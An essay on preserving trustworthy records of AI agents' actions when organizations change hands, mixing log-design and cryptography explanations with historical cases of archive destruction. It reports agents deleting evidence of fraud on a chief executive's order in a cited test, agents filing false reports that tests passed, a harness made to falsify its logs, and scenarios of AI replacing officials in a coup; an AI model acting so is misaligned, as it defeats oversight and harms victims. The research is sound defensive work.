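# Keeping AI agent records trustworthy across hostile changes in leadership

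## What an agent record is and how a change of leadership threatens it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending a payment or changing a file, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Governments and companies now give agents work that clerks and caseworkers used to do. The organization that runs an agent usually holds the only detailed account of what the agent did, and that account could incriminate the people in charge. The problem is worst at a handover, when different people take control of the systems that hold the account, whether through an election, a coup, a dismissal, a corporate takeover or a bankruptcy. Outgoing leaders may want to erase the account, and their successors may want to forge it, bury it or use it against enemies.

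### Agents, harnesses and logs

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The program that runs the loop is called the harness. When an event occurs, such as an incoming message or a scheduled trigger, the harness combines its standing instructions, stored memory, descriptions of the available tools and the new request into one text, which it sends to a language model. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the named tool with the given arguments, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the loop reaches a step limit.

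The harness, not the model, interacts directly with databases and bank accounts. It usually also writes the log, a time-ordered list of entries describing what the agent did, so the same program both carries out the actions and logs them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. The record includes the log as well as the approvals, instructions and outside evidence that someone would need to judge an action, such as the letter an applicant received.

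In an imaginary licensing agency, AI agents take 1,000 actions a day, such as checking forms, requesting documents, and granting or refusing licences. In March the head of the agency orders the agents to refuse 40 applicants who meet every legal condition but support the opposition. When a new head takes over on 1 June, the agents have taken 92,000 actions since 1 March, so the unlawful refusals make up about one entry in 2,300. Each looks like any other refusal unless its entry also includes the order that led to it.

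### What one entry should hold

| Part of the entry | What it holds | One refusal in March |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The request and the standing instructions that the agent received | "Refuse the 40 applicants on the attached list" |
| Authority | The person or office that gave or approved the instruction, and the permissions that the agent held | Office of the agency head; permission to grant and refuse licences |
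| Model version | The model name that the harness requested, the name that the provider reported, and the harness version | Both names and the version number |
| Tool call | The tool and its exact arguments | Set application 20417 to "refused" |
| Result | What the tool returned | The database confirms the change |
| Time | When the instruction arrived and when the tool ran | 12 March, 14:20:31 and 14:22:09 |

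Many logs contain less than this. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, treats operation identifiers, timestamps and status codes as insufficient without the contents of the input and the result. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

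*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a tool for auditing agents that logs both model names, because a name that a customer requests may not correspond to one stable model. A successor who wants to test whether the agent would have refused those applicants without the March instruction has to know which model to rerun.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) splits the entry more finely, into eight fields. It separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran, and the observable outcome from the agent's interpretation of it. The second separation matters when an agent reports a success that never happened. The design deliberately omits the model's reasoning because reasoning traces vary between providers and versions, raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may fall under contracts that forbid logging them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, by contrast, includes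 plans and rationales among the things a log may hold. For a successor, losing the reasoning seems tolerable if the instruction survives, since an order to refuse 40 named people is better evidence of motive than a model's commentary on that order.

Entries also have to be linked to each other. A sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) ties each tool call to a session, a user, a plan and the permission that allowed it, so that an investigator can find every call that followed a particular change of plan. Nian and colleagues describe a log without such links, in which an agent reads customer files and then sends an email. The log records both steps but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent followed the rules or got around them.

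They also prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, such as "who approved this", and none of the relevant entries contains it, no one can tell from the log whether anyone broke the rule, however many events it lists. If the licensing agency never records who authorized its decisions, for example, its 92,000 entries will not show who ordered the refusals.

### Agents replace people who could have refused and testified

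An official leaves a different kind of evidence. On 11 September 1972 John Dean, an aide to President Richard Nixon, gave Johnnie Walters, head of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a list of people to investigate. Nixon had wanted a commissioner who would do what he was told. Walters answered that acting on the list would be "disastrous", according to TIME's *More Evidence*, and took the matter to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe, Government Executive's *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (1997) recounts. The following year, the journal Tax Notes reports, he gave it to congressional investigators. He also swore an affidavit about the order he had refused.

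Agents could remove people like Walters from the chain. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, and that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace them with systems loyal to one person. In one of its scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks for legality. Forethought's later piece, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, discusses the loss of people who refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly, and cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine agents at the tax agency that pick political opponents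 for audits and leave no record of a conscious decision to do so.

One of two serious replies is that bureaucratic resistance has no special claim to legitimacy. Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in DiNapoli (2026), holds that the real constraint on presidential power "has always been practical, not constitutional", and an article in Lawfare concedes that reasonable people differ over how far such resistance is a proper check on the executive. The case for a record does not depend on settling that dispute, because even if an elected leader is entitled to prompt obedience, it does not follow that the leader is entitled to keep the orders secret afterwards.

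The other reply is that the agents themselves could refuse. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic tells its Claude models to regard themselves as some of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to take part, as a soldier or an employee might. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that this document does not govern the models Anthropic deploys to the US Department of Defense.

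Tests give mixed results. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) put 16 models in charge of staff messages at a fictional trading company. The messages showed that an employee had found fraud, had gone to confront the chief executive and was now bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asked the agent to delete everything that employee had written that day. Over ten runs per model, the agents deleted evidence in 105 of 160 cases. Four models never did, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help every time. The rate is weak evidence about current models, because the prompt told the agents to obey the chief executive and protect profits, some models may have recognized a test, and the experiment dates from January 2026. The differences between models matter more, because a leader who can choose the model can choose one that complies.

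Forethought also sees an opportunity, because agents are in principle easier to audit than people. They produce written reasoning and records as they work, and other AI systems can read those in large volumes. Forethought wants comprehensive logs of government AI use, with the legal status of federal records. An agent's log could hold far more detail than Walters's safe did, but unlike Walters, the log stays in the custody of whoever runs the agency.

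### Four threats to the record

Leaders can prevent the record from existing. The head of the licensing agency could switch off logging for one day, or give the order by telephone to a technician who loads a bare list of 40 names. Contracts that forbid the model provider to retain data remove another source of evidence. Companies also avoided creating records before agents existed. At the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which entered bankruptcy in November 2022, the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, often used messaging applications that deleted messages after a short time, and he encouraged employees to do the same. Supervisors approved payments by replying to a chat message with an emoji. The chief executive who took over found hardly any lasting record of how people had made decisions.

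Where a log exists, outgoing leaders can delete or edit it, as departing governments have done with paper records. Edits are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. Deleting 40 entries may leave a gap in the numbering, but the log still looks complete if someone changes the authority field from "office of the agency head" to "automatic rule". A dismissed chief executive may keep administrator access for a few hours, and the sellers of a company have weeks before the sale closes in which to delete or alter records. They can also use agents to do it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

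A hostile new head could forge a March instruction in the name of a civil servant who had no part in the affair. The new head could also mislead the public without forging anything, by releasing 25 of the 40 refusals and holding back the 15 that a current ally approved. Similar motives arise in business. An acquirer who regrets the price may want grounds to sue the sellers, and an insolvency administrator may want someone to recover money from. Even a truthful record can be used to persecute people, since the March list identifies 40 supporters of one party and the entries around it name the junior staff who handled their files. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends that an action record be minimal enough to protect privacy, and that people affected by an action see only the part that concerns them.

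A successor who shares the guilt can keep the record hidden without altering or deleting anything, so no test for alteration will catch them. Suppose the new head was the deputy who passed on the list. She could classify the log, turn down requests to see it and wait for the retention period to run out. A chief executive promoted from within may have the same reason to keep quiet, as may an acquirer that has taken on the company's legal liabilities.

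### What a successor needs

An honest successor who arrives on 1 June and wants to establish what happened in March needs six things:

1. The harness, or something outside it, captured the refusals, with enough detail to reconstruct each one.
2. Nothing is missing. This property is completeness: every relevant action has an entry, so the successor can say that there were 40 such refusals and no forty-first.
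3. Nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. This property is integrity.
4. The contents survive somewhere, even if the agency's own servers do not.
5. Someone who is willing to help can decrypt them.
6. A court or legislature can rely on them, which means that a witness can explain how the system produced the log and who has held it since.

Nian and colleagues instead list five conditions for a defensible audit. The auditor must be able to recover the actions, recover their context, decide whether they complied with policy, trace who was responsible, and trust the evidence. Most of these conditions detail what the first three needs require of a log. Nian and colleagues do not list survival and decryption separately, and an ordinary audit hardly requires them to, because the auditor works for an organization that still has its files. Their scale for the strength of evidence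 runs from no protection to digital signatures that a third party can verify, but even a log with such signatures can be lost with the disk that holds it.

The needs also conflict. Spreading copies among many holders makes the record harder to suppress but easier to leak. Restricting access to the contents protects the 40 applicants from a vengeful successor, but it can also prevent an honest successor from reading the record.

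### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, computed by a function that turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If an outsider recorded the hash of the March log on 1 April, anyone with a copy of the log can recompute the hash in June and compare the two to see whether even one character differs. This check works only if the outgoing head could not also replace the recorded hash.

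A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key, which the signer keeps secret. The private key is mathematically linked to a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the data, usually in the form of its hash, with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact data, and nobody without the private key can feasibly make a signature that passes. This stops an outsider from forging a March instruction, but a new head who has taken over the signing server can still sign an entry today and date it 12 March. A valid signature also does not show that an entry is true. Dai and colleagues stress that a seal that the harness computes over its own record shows only that the record is unchanged since the harness wrote it.

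Encryption hides an entry's contents by using a key to turn them into what looks like noise, and only someone with the right key can turn them back. In the simplest form, the same key does both, so anyone who can write encrypted entries can also read them. With public-key encryption, the agency encrypts each entry with a public key and someone else holds the matching private key, so the agency can add entries that it cannot later read. Encryption does not prevent deletion, and losing the key needed to read the data has the same effect as deleting it. If the head who left on 31 May held the only private key, the successor cannot read any of the 92,000 entries, even though they are intact.

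## What destroyed and rescued government archives show

State archives, most of them on paper, provide the best evidence of how leaders treat incriminating records when they expect to lose control of them. Archivists, judges, historians and a truth commission have documented five cases in unusual detail. Officials destroyed records in East Germany, South Africa, Britain's colonies and the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), while officials in Guatemala denied that an archive of some 80 million pages existed.

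### East Germany, 1989 and 1990

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police and intelligence service. In 1989 it had 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million people (Jedlitschka, *The Lives of Others*, 2012). By that autumn demonstrators were gathering outside its offices. On 6 November the minister, Erich Mielke, gave the first order to destroy papers in the district offices (German History in Documents and Images, online collection), and staff at headquarters in East Berlin soon began destroying their own files. The Berlin Wall opened three days after Mielke's order, and the first free election followed in March 1990.

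Stasi staff burned, pulped and shredded what they could. In a report carried by LAist, a Californian news outlet, an archivist says the shredders at headquarters ran day and night until they burned out, and staff then tore pages by hand and stuffed them into sacks. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *Section 10* says smoke rose from Stasi buildings and many files from local branches around Leipzig turned up on public rubbish dumps. The Stasi-Mediathek's *Meldung des Berliner Rundfunks zur Vernichtung von Stasi-Akten* records that a Stasi officer confirmed the rumours of destruction in a radio interview. On 4 and 5 December, citizens occupied a number of regional and district offices. In the Leipzig district alone, 10,000 metres of files and 3.7 million index cards survived. The DDR Museum's *From scraps of paper to mountains of files* says demonstrators stormed the headquarters on 15 January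 1990.

The occupations slowed the losses but did not end them. In the first half of 1990 the interim government and the Round Table, where opposition groups sat with the old parties, approved the destruction of more records, including those of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch. The Bundesarchiv's *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents* notes that these approvals came amid resistance and pressure. On 26 February 1990 the Council of Ministers passed a resolution under which most of the Stasi's disks and magnetic tapes were destroyed. Activists saved about 20,000 of them.

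About 158 kilometres of Stasi records survived, counting paper, index cards and microfiche, along with some 16,000 bags of hand-torn pages. The Bundesarchiv estimates that the bags hold 40 to 55 million pages. Archivists have glued together 1.7 million pages from 600 bags. A computer-assisted project reassembled another 91,000 pages before it stalled, at a cost of about 6.5 million euros, or roughly 71 euros a page. In 1991 the new records office disposed of a few thousand other bags because the paper in them had been machine-shredded too finely for archivists to use.

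Some of the most valuable surviving records were outside the country. In 2000 and 2001 the CIA handed over the "Rosenholz" files, around 300,000 images of index cards the foreign intelligence branch used to manage its spies. Jedlitschka writes that it remains unclear how the CIA got them. In 1998 archivists had already worked out the structure of one of that branch's databases from the rescued electronic media, which let them list every document a given agent had delivered.

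German prosecutors used Stasi files in the 1990s to pursue crimes such as shootings at the border, and public employers used them to screen out former informants. The Stasi Records Act of 1991 let victims read their own files. How much the Stasi destroyed in total is still unknown.

### South Africa before and after April 1994

In the years before South Africa's first democratic election in April 1994, the apartheid state's security services systematically destroyed records. *The Destruction of Records*, a chapter of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's report on apartheid-era abuses, dates the start to 1991 for the National Intelligence Service, 1992 for the police Security Branch and 1993 for the military. On 2 June 1993 the cabinet approved guidelines that allowed department heads across the government to destroy "state sensitive" records. The commission concluded that the main purpose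 was to keep the records from the next government.

South African government lawyers had made it easier to destroy state records by narrowing what counted as an archive. In 1991 the public learned that the intelligence service had destroyed its recording of a 1989 meeting between Nelson Mandela and President P. W. Botha. The State Archives Service objected that its director had not authorized the destruction, as the Archives Act of 1962 required. State legal advisers replied that sensitive documents were by "their nature" not archives, so the Act did not cover them. A second opinion added that sound recordings were not archives either, because nobody had written them.

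In July 1993 a circular advised all departments to destroy classified papers received from elsewhere. The director of archives hesitated, and a staff member reportedly leaked the circular to the press and then to Brian Currin, the head of Lawyers for Human Rights. Currin went to court. In a settlement on 27 September, the government agreed that classification alone did not exempt a record from the Act. Five weeks later a new state legal opinion revived the exemption without mentioning the settlement.

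The intelligence headquarters alone destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm in six to eight months of 1993, using a steelworks furnace in Pretoria and a second site outside Johannesburg. The Security Branch also sent material to private paper companies. Its March 1992 order to destroy records covered paper, microfilm, the computer database and any documentation that referred to the records. It seems the order was passed on by word of mouth, and the commission never established who had issued it.

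The records that survived often did so because officials disobeyed instructions or followed routine. Eleven Security Branch offices still had some operational files. Against instructions, three offices had kept lists of the records they sent to headquarters for destruction. Investigators found eleven back-up tapes of the central database, and technicians could read seven of them. The prisons department's files on Mandela and other prisoners were still in excellent condition. A small directorate in the justice ministry had ignored the 1993 guidelines. Its files ran from 1949 to 1991 and drew on information that the police and both intelligence services had sent it. The only sizeable military collection that survived from the state's security management system was 54 boxes set aside for an inquest.

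The commission held the cabinet, the intelligence service and the Security Branch culpable. It also blamed the State Archives Service for weakness and the liberation movements for not raising the matter in the negotiations. Between 1990 and 1994 the director of archives never used the Act to start a criminal investigation. The destruction continued after the election. The new National Intelligence Agency, formed in 1995, kept destroying files it had inherited from the intelligence services of the former "homelands" (territories that apartheid had set apart for black South Africans). It did so until November 1996, in defiance of two government bans.

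### Britain's colonies and the "migrated archives"

Colonial administrators in the Gold Coast set up a committee in 1956 to decide which papers the government of independent Ghana should not see. In 1961 Iain Macleod, the colonial secretary, turned such practices into standard instructions for the remaining colonies. The programme became known as Operation Legacy. One of those colonies was Kenya, where British forces had used mass detention and torture to fight the Mau Mau uprising. Kenya became independent in December 1963.

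The instructions barred governors from leaving behind papers that might embarrass the British government, its police, soldiers or informers, might compromise intelligence sources, or might be "used unethically" by ministers in the new government. In Kenya officials sorted papers into "legacy" files, which the successors would inherit, and "watch" files, which staff would destroy or send to Britain. Only British subjects of European descent could take part. When staff removed a watch file from a series, they put a dummy in its place to keep the numbering continuous. If a series would have needed too many dummies, they removed the whole section. Staff burned papers or dumped them at sea, and sent certificates of destruction to London. They had reason to be discreet, because Indian newspapers had reported the smoke over Delhi when officials burned papers there in the 1940s.

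About 20,000 files from 41 territories went to Britain and stayed in government stores for decades. Kenya asked for its records in 1967, 1974 and the early 1980s, and Britain refused each time. The files seem to have survived partly because nobody made a decision. In 1995 officials considered destroying them but did nothing. In 2007 the UK National Archives was willing to let them be destroyed as probable duplicates, until junior staff pointed out that they might matter.

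In 2011, after Kenyan veterans had sued over torture in the detention camps, the Foreign Office admitted that it had the files. Most of the collection became public in 2012 and 2013. In June 2013 the government expressed regret and agreed to settle with 5,228 claimants for £19.9 million, including legal costs. An internal inquiry by a former diplomat blamed poor management for the long concealment. The historians Mandy Banton and Shohei Sato doubt that mismanagement alone explains it, and the repeated refusals of Kenya's requests support their doubt.

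### The CIA's interrogation tapes

Between April and December 2002 the CIA filmed interrogations of two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, on 92 videotapes. Jose Rodriguez, the CIA's head of operations, approved destroying the tapes on 8 November 2005. An outside inquiry was possible at the time, though no change of government was near. Senator Carl Levin had proposed an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) traces the renewed interest in destroying the tapes to fear of that commission. On 31 October a CIA legal officer warned that a commission might ask for tapes "that should have been destroyed in the normal course of business 2 years ago".

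Rodriguez (2005), in *CIA Cable*, approved the destruction of the CIA's interrogation videotapes and gave as one reason that neither the law nor the agency's inspector general required it to keep them. The cable's time stamp corresponds to 13:55 in Washington, before the Senate voted down Levin's proposal for a commission on detainee treatment at 17:37 that day. The field station confirmed the destruction less than twelve hours after the cable.

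A court had ordered the CIA to identify such material more than a year earlier, in a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and others. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Hellerstein (2011) found that the agency should have disclosed the tapes, but he could not conclude that the people who destroyed them knew of his orders. An internal email from two days after the approval reports Rodriguez's view that the "heat from destroying is nothing compared to what it would be" if the public saw the tapes.

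Only written accounts of the tapes survived, and nobody can now check them against the recordings. A CIA lawyer went through all the tapes in late 2002, partly in fast forward, and reported that the interrogators' cables described the methods accurately and that the sessions contained "nothing remarkable." The inspector general's staff watched the same tapes in May 2003. They counted 83 uses of the waterboard, found that the interrogators used far more water than the method approved by the Justice Department called for, and noted that eleven tapes were blank. They made no copies and left the tapes with the clandestine service.

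The CIA admitted the destruction in December 2007, after the press had already learned of it. A special prosecutor investigated for almost three years and brought no charges. Hellerstein declined to hold the agency in contempt because it had since identified 800 related documents and adopted new preservation rules, but he made it pay the plaintiffs' legal costs. The plaintiffs replied that the new rules would not have stopped Rodriguez, who had defied orders, according to the CIA's former general counsel. ProPublica's *Haspel, Spies and Videotape* reports that an internal review had found "no fault" with Gina Haspel, the other main subject of the investigation, before she was nominated to lead the CIA in 2018.

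The destruction also backfired by helping to persuade the Senate committee to vote 14–1 for a full review of the interrogation programme, according to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* (2014). The resulting classified study is 6,700 pages long, Feinstein told the Senate in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014).

### Guatemala's police archive

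Guatemala's National Police was so involved in the violence of the 1960–1996 civil war that the peace accord required the state to disband it. No order to destroy its archive has been found. The government and the police instead denied that the files existed, even to the truth commissions that the United Nations and the Catholic Church each ran in the 1990s, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Guatemalan National Police Archive*.

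On 5 July 2005, staff of Guatemala's state human rights office went to a munitions depot in Guatemala City to look into complaints about badly stored explosives. *From Silence to Memory*, from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, describes how they found five buildings full of decaying paper. These were the records of the National Police, which had been dissolved eight years earlier. The University of Oregon Libraries' *Guatemala's National Police Historical Archive* puts the collection at almost 80 million pages. The records go back to the late nineteenth century and seem to have survived because they were neglected.

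Archivists began to clean and scan the files with foreign money and equipment. The National Security Archive reports that by 2011 the public could see some 12 million images, about 15% of the total, and that the University of Texas hosted a copy online. In October 2010 a Guatemalan court relied on documents from these files when it convicted two former policemen of the 1984 disappearance of Edgar Fernando García, a student and union activist.

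Later governments were less friendly to the police archive. After visits in 2023 and 2025, the National Security Archive (2025) reported that intense official hostility had harmed the archive and that conditions there were deteriorating. A rescued archive can therefore face a second hostile handover. In this case, the pages copied to Texas are much safer than the rest.

### Which lessons hold across the cases

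| Case | When destruction or concealment began | When outsiders learned of it | Where the main evidence survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | About four months before the first free election | Within weeks | Occupied offices, bags of torn pages, the CIA |
| South Africa | About three years before the first democratic election | From 1991, with a full account only in 1998 | Other departments, regional offices, back-up tapes |
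| Kenya under Britain | About two and a half years before independence | 2011, some 47 years after independence | British government stores |
| CIA tapes | While the Senate was considering an inquiry | After two years | Cables, emails, the inspector general's report |
| Guatemala | By the truth commissions of the 1990s | 2005, eight years after the force's dissolution | The police's own depot |

When officials expected a handover, they started destroying records well before it. The exception was the Stasi, which started late because it was taken by surprise. Officials who can see an election or independence coming have years to destroy records, so protection that begins on the successor's first day is too late. South Africa's two bans on destroying records date from June and November 1995, more than a year after the election. The CIA case shows that something other than a handover can also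 trigger destruction. Records remain at risk after a handover too, as East Germany's interim government and South Africa's new intelligence agency both showed.

Orders to destroy records often left traces, because large-scale destruction involves many people, and they want protection from blame. The South African circular, the CIA cable and the British certificates all exist because someone wanted proof that the destruction was authorized or completed. The Security Branch, however, gave its order orally. The resulting destruction was among the most thorough, and investigators could reconstruct the order only from its effects and from lists that three offices had kept against instructions.

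Duplicates were the most likely records to survive, but only when the people holding them did not answer to whoever wanted them destroyed, or chose to disobey. South Africa's circular of July 1993 targeted duplicates by telling departments to destroy papers that had come from elsewhere. In November 1991 the intelligence service had also called in every department's papers from the State Security Council, the body that coordinated security policy, supposedly to assemble a complete set. When archivists received that set in 1995, it had large gaps. A former official attributed them to routine destruction in the 1980s, while the commission suspected that the papers had been recalled so that they could be purged. Distance alone did little to protect Kenya's files, which were 7,000 kilometres away but held by the government they incriminated.

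Physical seizure decided the outcome in East Germany, though it came too late for the records already shredded. The public could see the smoke and knew the Stasi's addresses, which may not be true of other destroyers. No comparable seizure happened elsewhere. Currin thought afterwards that the only way to enforce the 1993 settlement would have been to tie the government's hands and confiscate its machinery.

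Delay itself caused harm. Most of the people British forces detained in the 1950s died before the 2013 settlement. Paper can survive in a damp depot, though in poor condition, but after only a few years, four of the eleven South African tapes had not been confirmed as readable.

Officials in South Africa and at the CIA both used lawful disposal as cover for destroying records, and in each case the argument depended on a definition. South African lawyers decided what counted as an archive, and Rodriguez relied on there being no requirement to keep the tapes. A narrow legal definition of a "record" could exempt an agent's log in the same way. But disposal is not suspicious in itself, because no state can keep everything. South Africa's archivists estimated that they preserved about 15% of state records between 1960 and 1994, and some national archives keep as little as 1%. The Bundesarchiv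 regards the 1990 destruction of the Stasi's card indexes on border crossings as consistent with ordinary data protection. These cases differ less in the rule than in who applied it. In South Africa, the heads of the incriminated departments decided for themselves. An outside archivist with real power to refuse would have been a better test of good faith than any wording in the Act.

### Archives as weapons for the next government

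Departing officials often say that their successors would misuse the files. The British instructions gave this as a reason to remove files, and the South African officials spoke of protecting sources. These claims were self-serving, and the destruction in South Africa went far beyond what such claims could justify. But the fear has some basis, as the clear example of the Stasi shows.

The Stasi collected about nine kilometres of files from Nazi Germany and used them in propaganda against West German politicians, some of whom had held office under Hitler. According to Jedlitschka, it sometimes manipulated the documents. Heinrich Lübke, the West German president from 1959 to 1969, could show that the Stasi had tampered with the files about him. Theodor Oberländer, a minister, had to leave office. A regime that holds the only originals can mix altered pages with true ones, and the people named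 in the files may have no other copy to check them against.

South Africa's disposal guidelines, which the Truth and Reconciliation Commission printed as an appendix, warned department heads that copies of some documents were probably already in private hands, that gaps in the files would invite the worst interpretation, and that the state would need the original to expose a forged copy. The warning did not persuade many of the people who received it. Still, it amounts to an argument, made by the side that was destroying records, that honest members of an outgoing government have their own reason to want an intact copy outside their successors' control.

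Some South African operatives took files for themselves as "insurance policies". In 1997 the intelligence agency found trunks of papers on the country's chemical and biological weapons programme, which its former head, Wouter Basson, had placed at a former colleague's premises. Private hoards preserve evidence, but their owners choose what goes into them and can use them for blackmail.

### The destructions nobody knows about

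All five cases are, to some extent, failures of concealment, because historians cannot list a case if officials destroy the records, every reference to them and the order itself, and nobody talks. British officials sought this kind of concealment when they instructed that successors should never learn of the watch series. The South African commission, which was legally required to determine which records people had destroyed to conceal abuses, asked in its report how it could establish that a record had existed if the papers pointing to it were gone too.

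In South Africa, the destruction of records came close to hiding a covert organization entirely. The national intelligence service funded the KwaZulu Intelligence Service as a secret project from 1986 to 1991. South Africa's truth commission found no surviving records of the project and relied on what former operatives said. Had they kept quiet, the service might not appear in the commission's report at all. Investigators also found no body of records from the Civil Cooperation Bureau, a covert military unit.

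This selection effect most inflates the lessons about rescue. Orders probably leave fewer traces, and duplicates probably survive less often, than the known cases suggest. It affects the lessons about how early destruction starts and the use of legal cover less, though the quietest and earliest campaigns are also the most likely to be missing. The known cases also come from places where a court, a legislature, a revolution or a truth commission later had the power to investigate. They are good evidence that certain methods of destruction work and that certain kinds of survival are possible, but not of how often either happens.

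### How an agent's log differs from a paper archive

Paper records were protected by their bulk, which made them slow to destroy. The South African intelligence service needed months and a furnace to get rid of 44 tons of them, and the Stasi wore out its shredding machines. In October 1991, the South African service had issued guidelines that moved security-relevant records to microfilm or electronic storage, partly because staff could erase them quickly there. An administrator at the licensing agency could delete all 92,000 entries since March in moments, without producing smoke or dumped paper that others might notice.

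Deletion can also be more complete for digital records than for paper. Archivists can recover a torn page because the pieces still carry its text. An encrypted log whose only key is gone is more like the machine-shredded paper that the German archivists threw away. Deletions are also easier to hide in digital records. British staff had to make dummy files one at a time to keep a series continuous, and they gave up when too many were needed. A short program can renumber all the remaining log entries to hide the gaps.

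Digital logs do have the advantage of being almost free to copy. The Guatemalan archivists needed six years and foreign aid to make 15% of their pages public, whereas the licensing agency could send a complete copy of its log off-site every night. Someone has to arrange that in advance, however. Much of what survived in South Africa did so because eleven scattered offices happened to keep paper that headquarters wanted destroyed, and a log kept in a single cloud account can't survive that way. The German case also suggests storing a description of the format with each copy, because archivists decoded the database only in 1998, eight years after activists rescued the media.

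Deleting an agent's logs may also involve fewer people than destroying government archives. The circular of July 1993 went to every government department, and one reader brought it to the newspapers and the Supreme Court. Deleting a log may take only one administrator, or an agent acting on that administrator's instruction, and the harness that carries out the instruction may also control whether it is logged.

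## Who writes the record of an agent's actions

Investigators of state archives could sometimes check one office's papers against another's, because many people had written them. Usually only the harness writes an agent's log. Hashes, signatures and off-site copies preserve whatever the harness wrote, including its errors and omissions. If the licensing agency's harness never logged the 40 refusals in March, they will be missing from every copy of the log, even though the signatures on those copies are valid.

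Harnesses already lose entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts one tool call per model reply. If a model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, though the records looked complete. They also found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

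Later forensic work can recover only a little of what a record leaves out. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in a model's text so that investigators can tell which of several agents wrote a passage. With all agent names removed, the method was correct 21% to 25% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. Even a perfect version would identify only which agent wrote a text, so it could not recover an unrecorded change that an agent made to a database.

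### What current harnesses keep

None of the sixteen open-source agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep a log that the software only adds to, and one of them also computes a checksum over it. The other thirteen have no such log. A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no checkable record. No person rechecked this particular result, and the audit left out closed-source products such as Claude Code.

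Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose agent programs and found partial system logging in one and none in the other three. They class log files as temporary state, which the software can delete once the agent's loop ends. *L3M* (2026) describes a stricter harness that numbers every log entry and stores it before any action it authorizes leaves the process, so a crash should not leave an action unrecorded. But a single process still writes the log, and whoever controls that process decides what goes into it.

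The agent's own summary of its work is less reliable than the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such summaries with session logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed, though it had never run a test program. Another reported that it had opened a request to merge code, though it had only inspected an earlier test run and read some files. Both false reports could be detected from the logs, so a harness's log is still useful when the harness records actions accurately.

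### What a reader can learn from a log

Dai and colleagues wanted to know what someone who was not present can establish from a harness's log alone. They gave five harnesses fourteen software repair tasks, eight that reproduced failures from production incidents and six from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. The team repeated these 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and made 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

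In one experiment, a harness called aider sealed its records with a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it so that later edits show. The experimenters made aider falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement the model had never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

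Readers did better than the seal, but still not well. The team made a copy of each of 115 records, with one item removed, changed or invented. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged the originals and copies without knowing which were which.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
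| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive because it also rejected two in five clean records. The team made the alterations with some care, so cruder ones would probably be easier to spot, and more capable models may do better. Omissions are harder to detect because a careful one leaves nothing in the text to notice. When the team directly asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether aider's records were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

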